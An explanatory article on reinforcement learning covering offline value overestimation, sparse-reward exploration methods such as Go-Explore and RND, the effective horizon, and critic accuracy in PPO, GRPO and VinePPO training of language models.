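An agent that acts while it learns can correct its overestimates. If it overrates an action, it takes the action, gets less reward than expected, and lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't make this correction because it learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and can't try actions itself. Developers use offline reinforcement learning when trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or driving.

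Suppose that in every recorded run of the junction example, the agent went far and then on to C. The learner correctly estimates from these runs that going far is worth 8.1. No run includes going near, so the network extrapolates its value from other inputs and happens to get 9. A learner that could act would go near once or a few times, collect 2, lower the estimate and switch to going far. The offline learner can't test its estimate this way, so it goes near whenever it is used and does worse than the agent that recorded the data.

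The more actions lack data, the more likely it is that one of them has a badly inflated estimate. Taking the maximum selects that estimate, which then enters the targets for earlier states. Common remedies include keeping the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, lowering the estimates of actions that are rare in the data, and computing targets only from actions in the data. All of them limit how far the agent can improve on the recorded behaviour. They would have prevented the mistake in the example above, but if near had really been worth 9, they would also have kept the agent from learning that.

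Fixed data can also make TD learning diverge, even without a maximum. An example in Sutton and Barto's textbook has two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. Moving from the first to the second gives a reward of 0. If w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the first update raises w to 1.08. This also raises the estimate for the second state, which raises the next target. If the data contain only this one move, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after a hundred updates it is about 2,200. An agent that continued from the second state would see what happened next and correct its estimate.

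Because of these problems, many researchers have treated poor value estimates as the main obstacle in offline learning. Seohong Park and colleagues questioned this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). They separated value learning from the step that turns values into a policy, and varied the amount of data for each. How the policy was extracted often affected performance more than how the values were learned. One popular method copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high advantage. It often did worse than a method that shifts the policy's actions toward higher estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the data. The first method can only choose among recorded actions, so it doesn't use all that the value function has learned about actions between them.

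They also found that many policies performed well in states like those in the data but poorly in the unfamiliar states they reached during use. Performance improved when they collected data from a wider range of states, even if the recorded behaviour was worse, and when they kept adjusting the policy with the learned values during use. In these tasks, the values contained useful information that was missing from the policies.

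*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) argues that value learning is an obstacle in longer tasks. Park and colleagues gave several offline methods up to a thousand times the usual amount of data, and on complex tasks many of the methods stopped improving well short of full success. The paper attributes this mainly to the number of steps between a decision and its outcome. Each TD update takes on the error in the next state's estimate, so errors can build up along a long chain of updates, and more data doesn't shorten the chain. Collecting several real rewards before using an estimate does shorten it, and methods that did this kept improving with more data.

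## What happens when rewards are sparse?

Long tasks are even harder if the agent gets no reward along the way. A sparse reward is zero on almost every step, like the result of a chess game or a robot's reward for getting a cup into a cupboard. Until the agent has received such a reward, its value estimates are all equal, so it can't use them to decide which states to move towards.

### A chain of twenty steps

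A simple example has 20 states in a row, with one right and one wrong action in each. The right action leads to the next state or, in the last state, earns a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0. A wrong action ends the attempt, and the agent starts again from the first state.

An agent that picks actions at random gets through the chain with probability (½)²⁰, or about once in 1.05 million attempts. Most attempts end after a step or two, so the first success takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

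Until the agent first receives a reward, Q-learning estimates that start at 0 don't change. With a discount factor of 0.9, every target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the actions tie in every state. A policy gradient method has the same problem, because every return is 0, which makes every estimated advantage and the gradient 0.

The random policy's true values rank the states correctly, rising from each state to the next, and one step of greedy policy improvement using the exact values would give the optimal policy. But without discounting, the right action in the first state is worth only 1/524,288 to a random agent, and the wrong one is worth 0. An agent that estimates these values from its own attempts will measure 0 for both until an attempt succeeds.

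### How value spreads back from the first reward

After finding the reward once, the agent still has to learn the values of the earlier states. Suppose it uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 1, so each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. The first success raises the estimate for state 20 from 0 to 1. The estimate for state 19 doesn't change, because the estimate for state 20 was still 0 when the agent moved there. The next time the agent moves from 19 to 20, the estimate for state 19 rises to 0.9. The estimate for state 18 rises on a later pass, and the first state reaches its correct value of 0.9¹⁹, or 0.135, after 20 passes in all.

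Getting back to those states is slow too. After the first success, the agent knows the right action only in state 20, and it still has to guess correctly in the 19 states before it. Reaching state 20 again, and so updating state 19, takes 524,288 attempts on average. Updating state 18 takes another 262,144, and the number halves for each earlier state. Spreading the value back to the start takes 1,048,574 attempts in total, about as many as finding the reward did.

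An agent can avoid most of this work by storing the successful run and training on it repeatedly. Twenty passes through the stored run, or a single pass in reverse order, are then enough to rank the right action first. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the first state needs about 200 forward passes to reach half its true value.

N-step learning is faster. With five real rewards in each target, every pass moves the value back five states, and four passes are enough. Monte Carlo learning needs only one pass, and it adds no noise here because the chain has no randomness once the actions are fixed.

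### When a small reward is closer

An agent can also find a small reward and stop looking for a larger one. Suppose the junction agent learns by Q-learning with a step size of 1, takes its best-looking action 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. It has tried near at S and stop at B, but has never been to C. It therefore prefers near and stop, and takes the other action at S or B only 5% of the time it is there.

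To reach C, the agent has to go far and then go on at B, which happens in one episode out of 400. The first visit teaches it that C is worth 10. The second visit, on average another 400 episodes later, raises the value of going on at B to 9. The agent then has to go far once more, which takes about 20 episodes, to learn that going far is worth 8.1. Learning all this takes about 820 episodes, while an agent that chose every action by tossing a coin would need about 10.

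Making a sparse reward denser can also make it misleading. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) give the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward given only at the machine is sparse. A reward for getting closer in a straight line is easy to find, but they call it deceptive because it may lead the robot into a dead end.

### Novelty bonuses

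If the agent in the chain remembered everything it had tried, it could return to the furthest state it had reached and take the other action there. It would finish the chain in 11 attempts on average and 21 at most. Several remedies for sparse rewards are designed to do something similar in problems with too many states to list.

One remedy is to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With a table of states, the bonus might be β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. The agent learns values from the sum of reward and bonus, so states that lead to unfamiliar places rank higher even before it has found any real reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus can change which policy is best, but it shrinks as the states become familiar.

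Researchers have tested such methods mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a pyramid of 24 rooms. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key to earn the first reward. DQN, which played mostly greedily but took some random actions, scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Go-Explore* (2019) lists earlier results for several other deep-learning agents without a bonus, all of which scored below 100.

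Screen images rarely repeat exactly, so counting visits to each one is of little use to an agent. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) instead used a statistical model of past images to estimate a count, and gave the agent a larger bonus reward when the count was low. With this bonus, a DQN agent averaged 3,439 points on Montezuma's Revenge by 100 million frames. The agent also mixed Monte Carlo returns into its training targets, which helps spread a reward's value back to earlier states once it has found the reward.

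A later method, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is high on unfamiliar images, so it can serve as the bonus. RND scored 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge.

Prediction error can stay high even when there is nothing to learn. A television showing random noise is always unpredictable, so an agent might keep watching it for the bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) addresses this by monitoring learning progress instead of relying on the error alone. It reports meaningful scores on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

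Another difficulty is that the bonus keeps changing. By the time the agent has learned to reach an unfamiliar room, the room is familiar and the bonus has shrunk. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that training a policy to follow this changing bonus wastes a great deal of experience.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues identify two more specific faults in earlier exploration methods. An agent may lose track of a promising place once the bonus there has faded, or its random actions may stop it from getting back there. In the chain, an agent that knows the first 19 right actions but takes a random action 10% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at each step, so it reaches state 20 on only 38% of attempts.

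Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited and the best route to each. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, takes random actions from there, and adds any new states to the archive. To keep the archive small, it groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking the screen image until similar frames look identical. The quickest way to return to a state is to restore a saved copy of the simulator.

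This search produces sequences of actions that can't cope with chance, so a second phase trains a policy that can. It uses a backward curriculum, which starts the agent near the end of a successful run and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. In the chain, the agent would first start in state 20 and need two attempts on average to find the right action. It would then start in state 19, where it again has only one action to guess, and so on. The whole chain would take about 40 attempts, but this method requires a successful run to begin with.

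Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, against a previous best of 11,618. When the cells recorded the player's room, position, level and keys, it scored 1,731,645, more than the human world record of 1.2 million. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of cells, and a designer may not know which features to choose in a less familiar problem.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search. Go-Explore found successful runs for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded 99% of the time. Because the count-based agent and Go-Explore used the same cells,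 comparing them gives better evidence than the game scores that returning to a state before exploring helps.

### The best scores in 2026

By 2026 the best score on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge had risen to 196,312. That is more than four times Go-Explore's score without such knowledge, but far below the 1,731,645 Go-Explore reached with it. The new score came from a method by Mhammedi and Cohan that, like Go-Explore, restores saved states. It runs many copies of a game at once, with each copy taking nearly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a clone of the copy that has the most reward. Ties are common when rewards are sparse, and the program breaks them by choosing the copy in the least familiar state, as measured by RND's prediction error. It doesn't train a policy during this search. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the measure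 of unfamiliarity, the search failed.

The researchers then trained policies with the backward curriculum, which took far more frames than searching for the rewards.

Wayfarer, the agent in Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), learns from a single copy of the game, without saved states. It learns which observations tend to occur close together in time and uses this to train ten skills for moving between parts of the game that are hard to reach from one another. It can choose a skill as if it were a single action, and skills run for five steps on average. Getting the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 ordinary decisions but only a handful of skills, so the agent has fewer choices to get right and the reward's value has fewer decisions to spread back through.

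| Method | Restores saved states? | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | 0 | −86 |
| RND | no | 8,152 | −3 |
| BYOL-Hindsight, a recent bonus method | no | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
| Wayfarer | no | 5,108 | −2.5 |
| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | yes | 196,312 | 101,972 |
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |

The agents trained for different numbers of frames and under somewhat different rules, so only large differences in their scores mean much. Lintunen and Machado claim the best results only among agents that learn from a single copy of the game. Three such agents they used for comparison (DQN, Rainbow and IQN) each had a median score of 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. In a shorter test with three runs per game, the skills raised Wayfarer's median score across ten hard games by a factor of 2.5, but its mean score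 by a factor of only 1.2. Wayfarer did worse than random play on one of the games, Skiing.

They know of no agent of this type that has achieved a positive score on Pitfall. Random play averages −229 because an agent loses points when it touches hazards, so it can gain more than 200 points just by avoiding them. That is a small, nearby improvement, like the 2 for going near at S, and it doesn't lead the agent to the treasure.

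Saved states are easy to restore in a simulator but usually not in the physical world. A robot can practise in simulation first, as the arm did, if the simulation is accurate enough.

### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn from attempts that miss the goal. The agent's network takes both the state and a goal as input. After a failed attempt, the algorithm relabels the run as if the goal had been a state the agent reached, and rewards the agent for reaching it.

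In the chain, one random attempt in eight gets at least as far as state 4. These attempts earn no reward for the original goal, but they succeed at the goal "reach state 4", so the agent can use them to learn the right actions in the first three states. If it then goes to state 4 and explores from there, it is eight times as likely to finish the chain.

The method needs a task with a goal to reach, and a way to check which other goals a run has reached. It also relies on the network generalising from nearby goals to more distant ones. Many tasks don't meet these requirements. For example, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is seldom the right answer to another problem worth training on.

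### The effective horizon

In the worst case, the number of attempts that random exploration needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Yet PPO and DQN, which explore mostly at random, solve many games. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property that separates the problems these algorithms solve from those they don't.

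"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" studied 155 deterministic problems from three standard collections: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. The researchers shortened the tasks where necessary, to between 10 and 200 steps, and listed every state, in some cases tens of millions of them. This let them calculate the exact action values of a policy that acts at random. They then checked whether acting greedily on those values was optimal, and whether PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps.

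| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy for random values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy policy for random values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

In about two-thirds of the problems (104 of 155), a single greedy improvement on random behaviour produced an optimal policy, as it does in Sutton and Barto's 4×4 grid. PPO solved 77% of these problems and 29% of the other 51.

The property can't be the whole explanation, because the 20-step chain has it too. What makes the chain hard is the number of attempts needed to measure the random policy's values. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore defined a simple algorithm that includes this cost. At each step, it tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m random runs to the end, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. The effective horizon is

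H = k + log_A m,

where A is the number of actions, and k and m are the values that make H smallest while still giving the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For a task of T steps, the algorithm needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience.

In the chain, an agent looking one action ahead needs roughly half a million (2¹⁹) random runs before any is likely to succeed. The effective horizon is therefore about 1 + 19 = 20, the full length of the task. If each right action earned a reward of 1, a single run per action would be enough to identify the right one, because it would return at least 1 and the wrong one would return 0. The effective horizon would then be 1.

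It would still be 1 if the agent received the total only at the end of each attempt, since the returns would be the same. Laidlaw and colleagues make this point with a similar example. A delay doesn't by itself make a task hard for an algorithm that uses complete returns. The original chain is hard because nearly every attempt has the same return.

The effective horizon predicted whether PPO would succeed with 86% accuracy, and was equally accurate for DQN. Always guessing that PPO succeeds would be right 61% of the time. Among the problems that PPO solved, the predicted and actual amounts of experience had a rank correlation of 0.81. DQN's results predicted PPO's slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.77, and an older bound based on the number of states had a correlation of only 0.26.

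The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting the effect of reward shaping. In 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An earlier measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. Calculating the effective horizon exactly also requires a complete table of the problem, so it is more useful for explaining past results than for planning a new project. Laidlaw and colleagues add that their analysis covers only deterministic problems and doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

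The effective horizon also depends on the policy used to explore. An agent that already picks the right action 80% of the time gets through the chain once in 87 attempts on average. Developers who train language models rely on this effect, because a model trained on a large amount of text already solves some problems before reinforcement learning begins.

### Training a language model from zero reward

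In a common form of training, a language model writes several answers to a problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct final answer and 0 for the others. GRPO, a policy gradient method, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Sparse rewards are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once.

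Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the problem using a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. The model gets a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from its centre, and has to give the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. On stars with ten branches of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path.

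None of the four training methods produced any successes on the large stars, though all four solved stars with three branches of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, had only zero advantages to work with.
- VinePPO gives each step of an answer its own advantage. It estimates the value of a partial answer by having the model complete it several times. Every completion failed, so every partial answer had a value of 0.
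- Rewarding Progress also scores each step, but has a different model complete the answers. When Prakash and Buvanesh used models that could already solve many of the large stars, about half of the steps or more received a nonzero advantage. The trained model still failed, and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the two models behaved too differently for one to guide the other.
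- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one answer right out of several, to encourage variety. The training either became unstable or stayed at zero.

VinePPO's values were more detailed, but they were all equal, so it failed in the same way as the chain example. A critic trained only on the final reward would also have had only zeros to learn from.

With Dr. GRPO unchanged, the model learned to solve the large stars when half of its training puzzles were stars with five branches of length five. Two easier kinds of puzzle did not help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of length two, it could look up the answer directly in the list, so it never learned to backtrack. Mixing all three kinds with the large stars also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which puzzles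 are suitable.

This may be because the large stars require the same procedure as the medium ones, only for longer. A model trained only on the medium stars solved about 65% of the large ones. Prakash and Buvanesh acknowledge that they tested a single task and that the results may not carry over to mathematics or programming.

### Easier problems or partial solutions?

In a 2026 paper, Qu and colleagues confirmed that changing the algorithm alone does little, but disputed the benefit of easier problems. They collected mathematics problems that their model couldn't solve in 128 attempts. They tried rewarding more random word choices, allowing larger updates towards rare correct answers, and rewarding success in any of several attempts. None of these made noticeably more problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

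They then mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, progress on those problems was faster at first but soon levelled off at a lower success rate. Adding problems with a 60% success rate was worse still. They attribute this to interference, in which training favours problems that already produce reward and the resulting changes to the network can hold back progress on the others.

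Two differences help reconcile these results. First, the star puzzles are all closely related, unlike most mathematics problems. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one slowed it down. Second, training on the large stars alone never earned a reward, so adding easier puzzles could hardly make the results worse. Training on the hard mathematics problems alone eventually earned some reward, and adding easy problems could interfere with that progress.

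*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) tests easier versions of problems that a model fails in all of 64 attempts. GRPO brings little or no improvement on the original problems. Rewriting them in more restricted formats raises the model's accuracy, and training on the resulting correct answers also improves its performance on the originals.

Qu and colleagues address this by showing the model the beginning of a human solution. For each hard problem, they find the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once, and ask the model to continue from there. Half of the training uses these openings and half uses the original problems. In the chain, providing the first ten actions would raise the chance of success from one in 1,048,576 to one in 1,024. The method resembles the backward curriculum, but the starting point stays fixed.

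With this help, the share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts was about 13% higher than with the mixtures of easy and hard problems. In competition mathematics, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48% to as much as 58%. The 48% was measured before any of this training, so the openings can't account for all of the gain.

Because the opening never moves back, it's not obvious why the model also gets better at problems without one. The researchers think the model often goes back over earlier steps while it reasons, so it learns from situations it could also reach by itself. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or rework anything in the opening. As they expected, it then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it.

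*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes further approaches, including more attempts per problem and supervised training on correct solutions before or during reinforcement learning. More attempts help only if the success rate isn't too low. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one reward.

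*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody yet knows which exploration methods from games, if any, work for large language models. Restoring a saved state, at least, is easy with a language model, since the state is just the text so far. Mhammedi and Cohan suggest searching over partial answers as they did over game states, and using the model's uncertainty to decide which ones to continue.

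## Do the critics used to train language models rank states correctly?

A language model's partly written answer is a state, and it has a value like any other state. Some developers train a critic to estimate these values. Others leave the critic out because it takes a lot of memory and they doubt that its estimates are useful enough to justify it. A critic for text is unusually easy to check, because researchers can have the model finish the same partial answer many times and compare how often it succeeds with the critic's estimate.

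### Text generation as a decision problem

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Chance plays no part in the transition, which simply adds the chosen token to the text. In problems with a checkable answer, every token earns a reward of 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers usually don't discount these rewards (γ = 1), so the return is always 1 or 0 and its average is a probability:

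V(s) = the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from s.

The same half-finished solution could be worth 0.9 to a strong model and 0.2 to a weak one.

Each token leads to only one possible next state, and tokens before the last earn nothing, so Q(s,a) = V(s′). The advantage of a token is therefore the change it makes to the chance of success:

A(s,a) = V(s′) − V(s).

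*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trigonometry problem. The model had correctly written that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, and then claimed that the only solution was x = 0. This claim lowered the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 0.992. A correct step in a counting problem raised the chance by 0.430. Such large changes are unusual. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) found that most steps in a model's answers to competition mathematics problems made little or no difference to its chance of success.

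Because the transitions are deterministic and the intermediate rewards are equal, ranking the next states by value is enough to identify the best token. Training also needs the size of the differences in value, because the size of an advantage determines how strongly a token is reinforced.

### PPO, generalized advantage estimation and GRPO

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is a policy gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. The model writes a batch of answers, the algorithm estimates an advantage for every token, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable. As in conservative policy iteration, the new policy has to stay close to the one that produced the data. PPO encourages this by maximising, for each token,

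min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

Here ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.30, raising its probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective further.

The critic is usually a second network that starts as a copy of the language model, but with an output layer that produces a single number. Training moves its prediction at every token towards the return of the whole answer, as in Monte Carlo learning. The critic and its training need 112 gigabytes of memory for a model with seven billion parameters, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues.

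PPO turns the critic's values into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up TD errors and gives less weight to later ones:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model writes a three-step answer that turns out to be wrong, and the critic's values before the three steps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2.

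| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

With λ = 0, the advantage of every step but the last is the change in the critic's value. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value before the step, R − V(s). Step 1 gets −0.5 even though it raised the chance of success, because this answer failed. If the critic is right, the model would succeed 60% of the time if it continued many times from the end of step 1. The average advantage would then be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the estimate with λ = 1 is correct on average but noisy. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried λ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best.

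GRPO has no critic. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, every token in a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The group average is an estimate of the prompt's value, and GRPO uses the same estimate for every later state. A critic can improve on this only if it can distinguish between the states within an answer.

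### Comparing a critic with sampled values

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the critic can rank states correctly. They trained two models with PPO on two collections of mathematics problems. Their most detailed analysis covers the larger model, DeepSeekMath 7B, on the harder collection, MATH. At each step of an answer, they had the model write 256 continuations and used the share that succeeded as the true value. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.03.

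They counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this value. The share of correct predictions started low and rose to about 65% during training. The remaining errors were often serious, with the critic giving high values to nearly hopeless states and low values to promising ones. The critic was also less accurate towards the end of an answer. The researchers suspect it had memorised how early steps tend to look, which didn't help with later steps because those vary more.

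The researchers then tested ranking directly. They had the model write five possible next steps from a single state and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest true value. A random choice would be right 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed close to 20% for most of training and improved only slightly.

Explained variance, a standard check on critics, had not revealed this. It measures how much of the variation in outcomes a critic predicts, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a constant guess. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which developers would normally take as a sign of a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well just by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 according to the problem, and never changes its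 prediction during an answer, has an explained variance of 0.81 but can't rank two continuations of the same answer.

Picking the best of five steps is hard when their values are close, and an agent loses little by confusing them. Still, estimates from only nine continuations per state identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

### Replacing the critic with sampling

Those nine-continuation estimates came from VinePPO, the method that failed on the large star puzzles because every continuation failed. VinePPO is PPO without a critic. For each step of a training answer, the model writes nine continuations of the text before that step and averages their rewards. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The model doesn't train on the continuations.

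Nine continuations give a rough estimate of a state's value. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.17, and the estimate can't be within 0.05 of the true value because it must be a multiple of one ninth. Yet 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates were that close, so most states must have had values near 0 or 1, where a few continuations are enough.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods with both models and on both collections. Writing the extra continuations made each training iteration up to twice as slow for the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. In the comparisons that Kazemnejad and colleagues timed, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one-third with the smaller one. Raising the number of continuations from one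 to three, and then to nine, improved accuracy each time.

VinePPO's gain may come from less noise in the outcome as well as from better values. With λ = 1, PPO computes the advantage by subtracting the critic's value from the outcome of a single answer, so even a perfect critic would leave that outcome's noise in the advantage. If a step has no effect on a state with value 0.5, PPO with a perfect critic gives the step an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on how the answer ends. VinePPO instead subtracts one average of sampled outcomes from another, and in the same case the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.24.

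Longer answers also require more computation, and answers in these experiments could be up to 1,024 tokens long. Generating nine continuations from each step of a 50-step answer adds 450 pieces of text. For this reason, researchers have more recently tried to fix the critic.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's values with values estimated by sampling along individual answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems, and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in each of 64 answers. The sampled values often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's values hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction, a pattern the researchers call value flattening.

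They trace it partly to the critic's loss. With λ = 1, the critic has the same target, R, at all T states of an answer. If v_t is its prediction at state t and v̄ is the average of its predictions, then

(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation. For a correct answer, predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.187, while a constant prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.160.

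Averaged over many answers, though, the same loss is lowest when the critic's values are accurate. Suppose every answer starts in a state worth 0.5, then half go on to a state worth 0.9 and half to one worth 0.1. Accurate predictions have an average loss of 0.17, while predicting 0.5 everywhere has a loss of 0.25. So the variance term can't make a critic predict the same value everywhere if the critic has enough data to learn which states lead to success. But a long piece of text seldom occurs twice in training, so the critic typically trains on a single outcome for each state and has to generalise from other answers.

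Li and colleagues propose a second cause, the similarity of neighbouring states. Successive states differ by one token, and the researchers found that the critic represents them almost identically and that their gradients are similar. Training on every token therefore repeats nearly the same update many times, which can make the critic's predictions more alike.

They also looked for flattening in FrozenLake, a small test problem in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. Moves are partly random, and a cell's value is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As the grid grew, the critic's values became smoother across the cells and less accurate. Training settings stayed the same for every grid size, so the critic had more cells to learn without a matching increase in training. The experiment shows that the problem isn't confined to language models, but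 too little training could explain the flattening here.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues apply the critic's loss at only three states per answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and add a fourth at 95% in answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still supplies a value at every token. Its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions. The trained model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. The gain was smaller with an eight-billion-parameter model, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

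Another comparison casts doubt on the explanation. With three states chosen at random, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random states limit the variance penalty to three predictions, just as fixed ones do, and they are seldom close together, since the closest two of three random points are on average an eighth of the answer apart. If the variance penalty and repeated updates were the main causes of PPO's lower score, random states should have brought much of the benefit of fixed ones. The position of the states evidently matters for some other reason too. One clue is that removing the state at 95% lowered the score only to 44.1% but raised the rate of repetitive text from 1% to 18%.

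### Does the critic get the direction of change right?

Wang and colleagues compared the values at nine points in each answer and checked whether the critic got the sign of each change right, which is easier than getting its size right. In the trigonometry example, the sampled value fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. Over the whole test, the critic of an eight-billion-parameter model had the right sign 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so after PPO training it did slightly worse than random guessing.

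The fall may be partly due to a change in which pairs were tested. The test leaves out pairs of points whose sampled values are equal, and these became more common as the policy changed. The number of usable pairs dropped from 2,765 to 1,991, and the later ones may have been harder to rank. But the critic did no better than chance even on the earlier pairs.

TPPO, their alternative, makes the critic predict changes. It relies on Bayes' rule, which becomes a simple sum when probabilities are written as log-odds, log(V/(1 − V)). If a token is three times as likely in answers that go on to succeed as in those that fail, it multiplies the odds of success by three. A state worth 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, so one such token raises its value to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.9. In symbols,

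log-odds of V(s_{t+1}) − log-odds of V(s_t) = log [P(a_t | s_t, success) / P(a_t | s_t, failure)].

The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability. It is trained only on whether the complete answer was right, and the numbers it learns are not guaranteed to equal the true ratios. In principle, a standard critic could produce the same values, and summing only makes some patterns easier to learn than others.

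Both TPPO and the sparse loss of Li and colleagues led to better models. The table gives the average scores, in percent, on seven mathematics tests.

| Study | Model | GRPO | PPO | PPO with the altered critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
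| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

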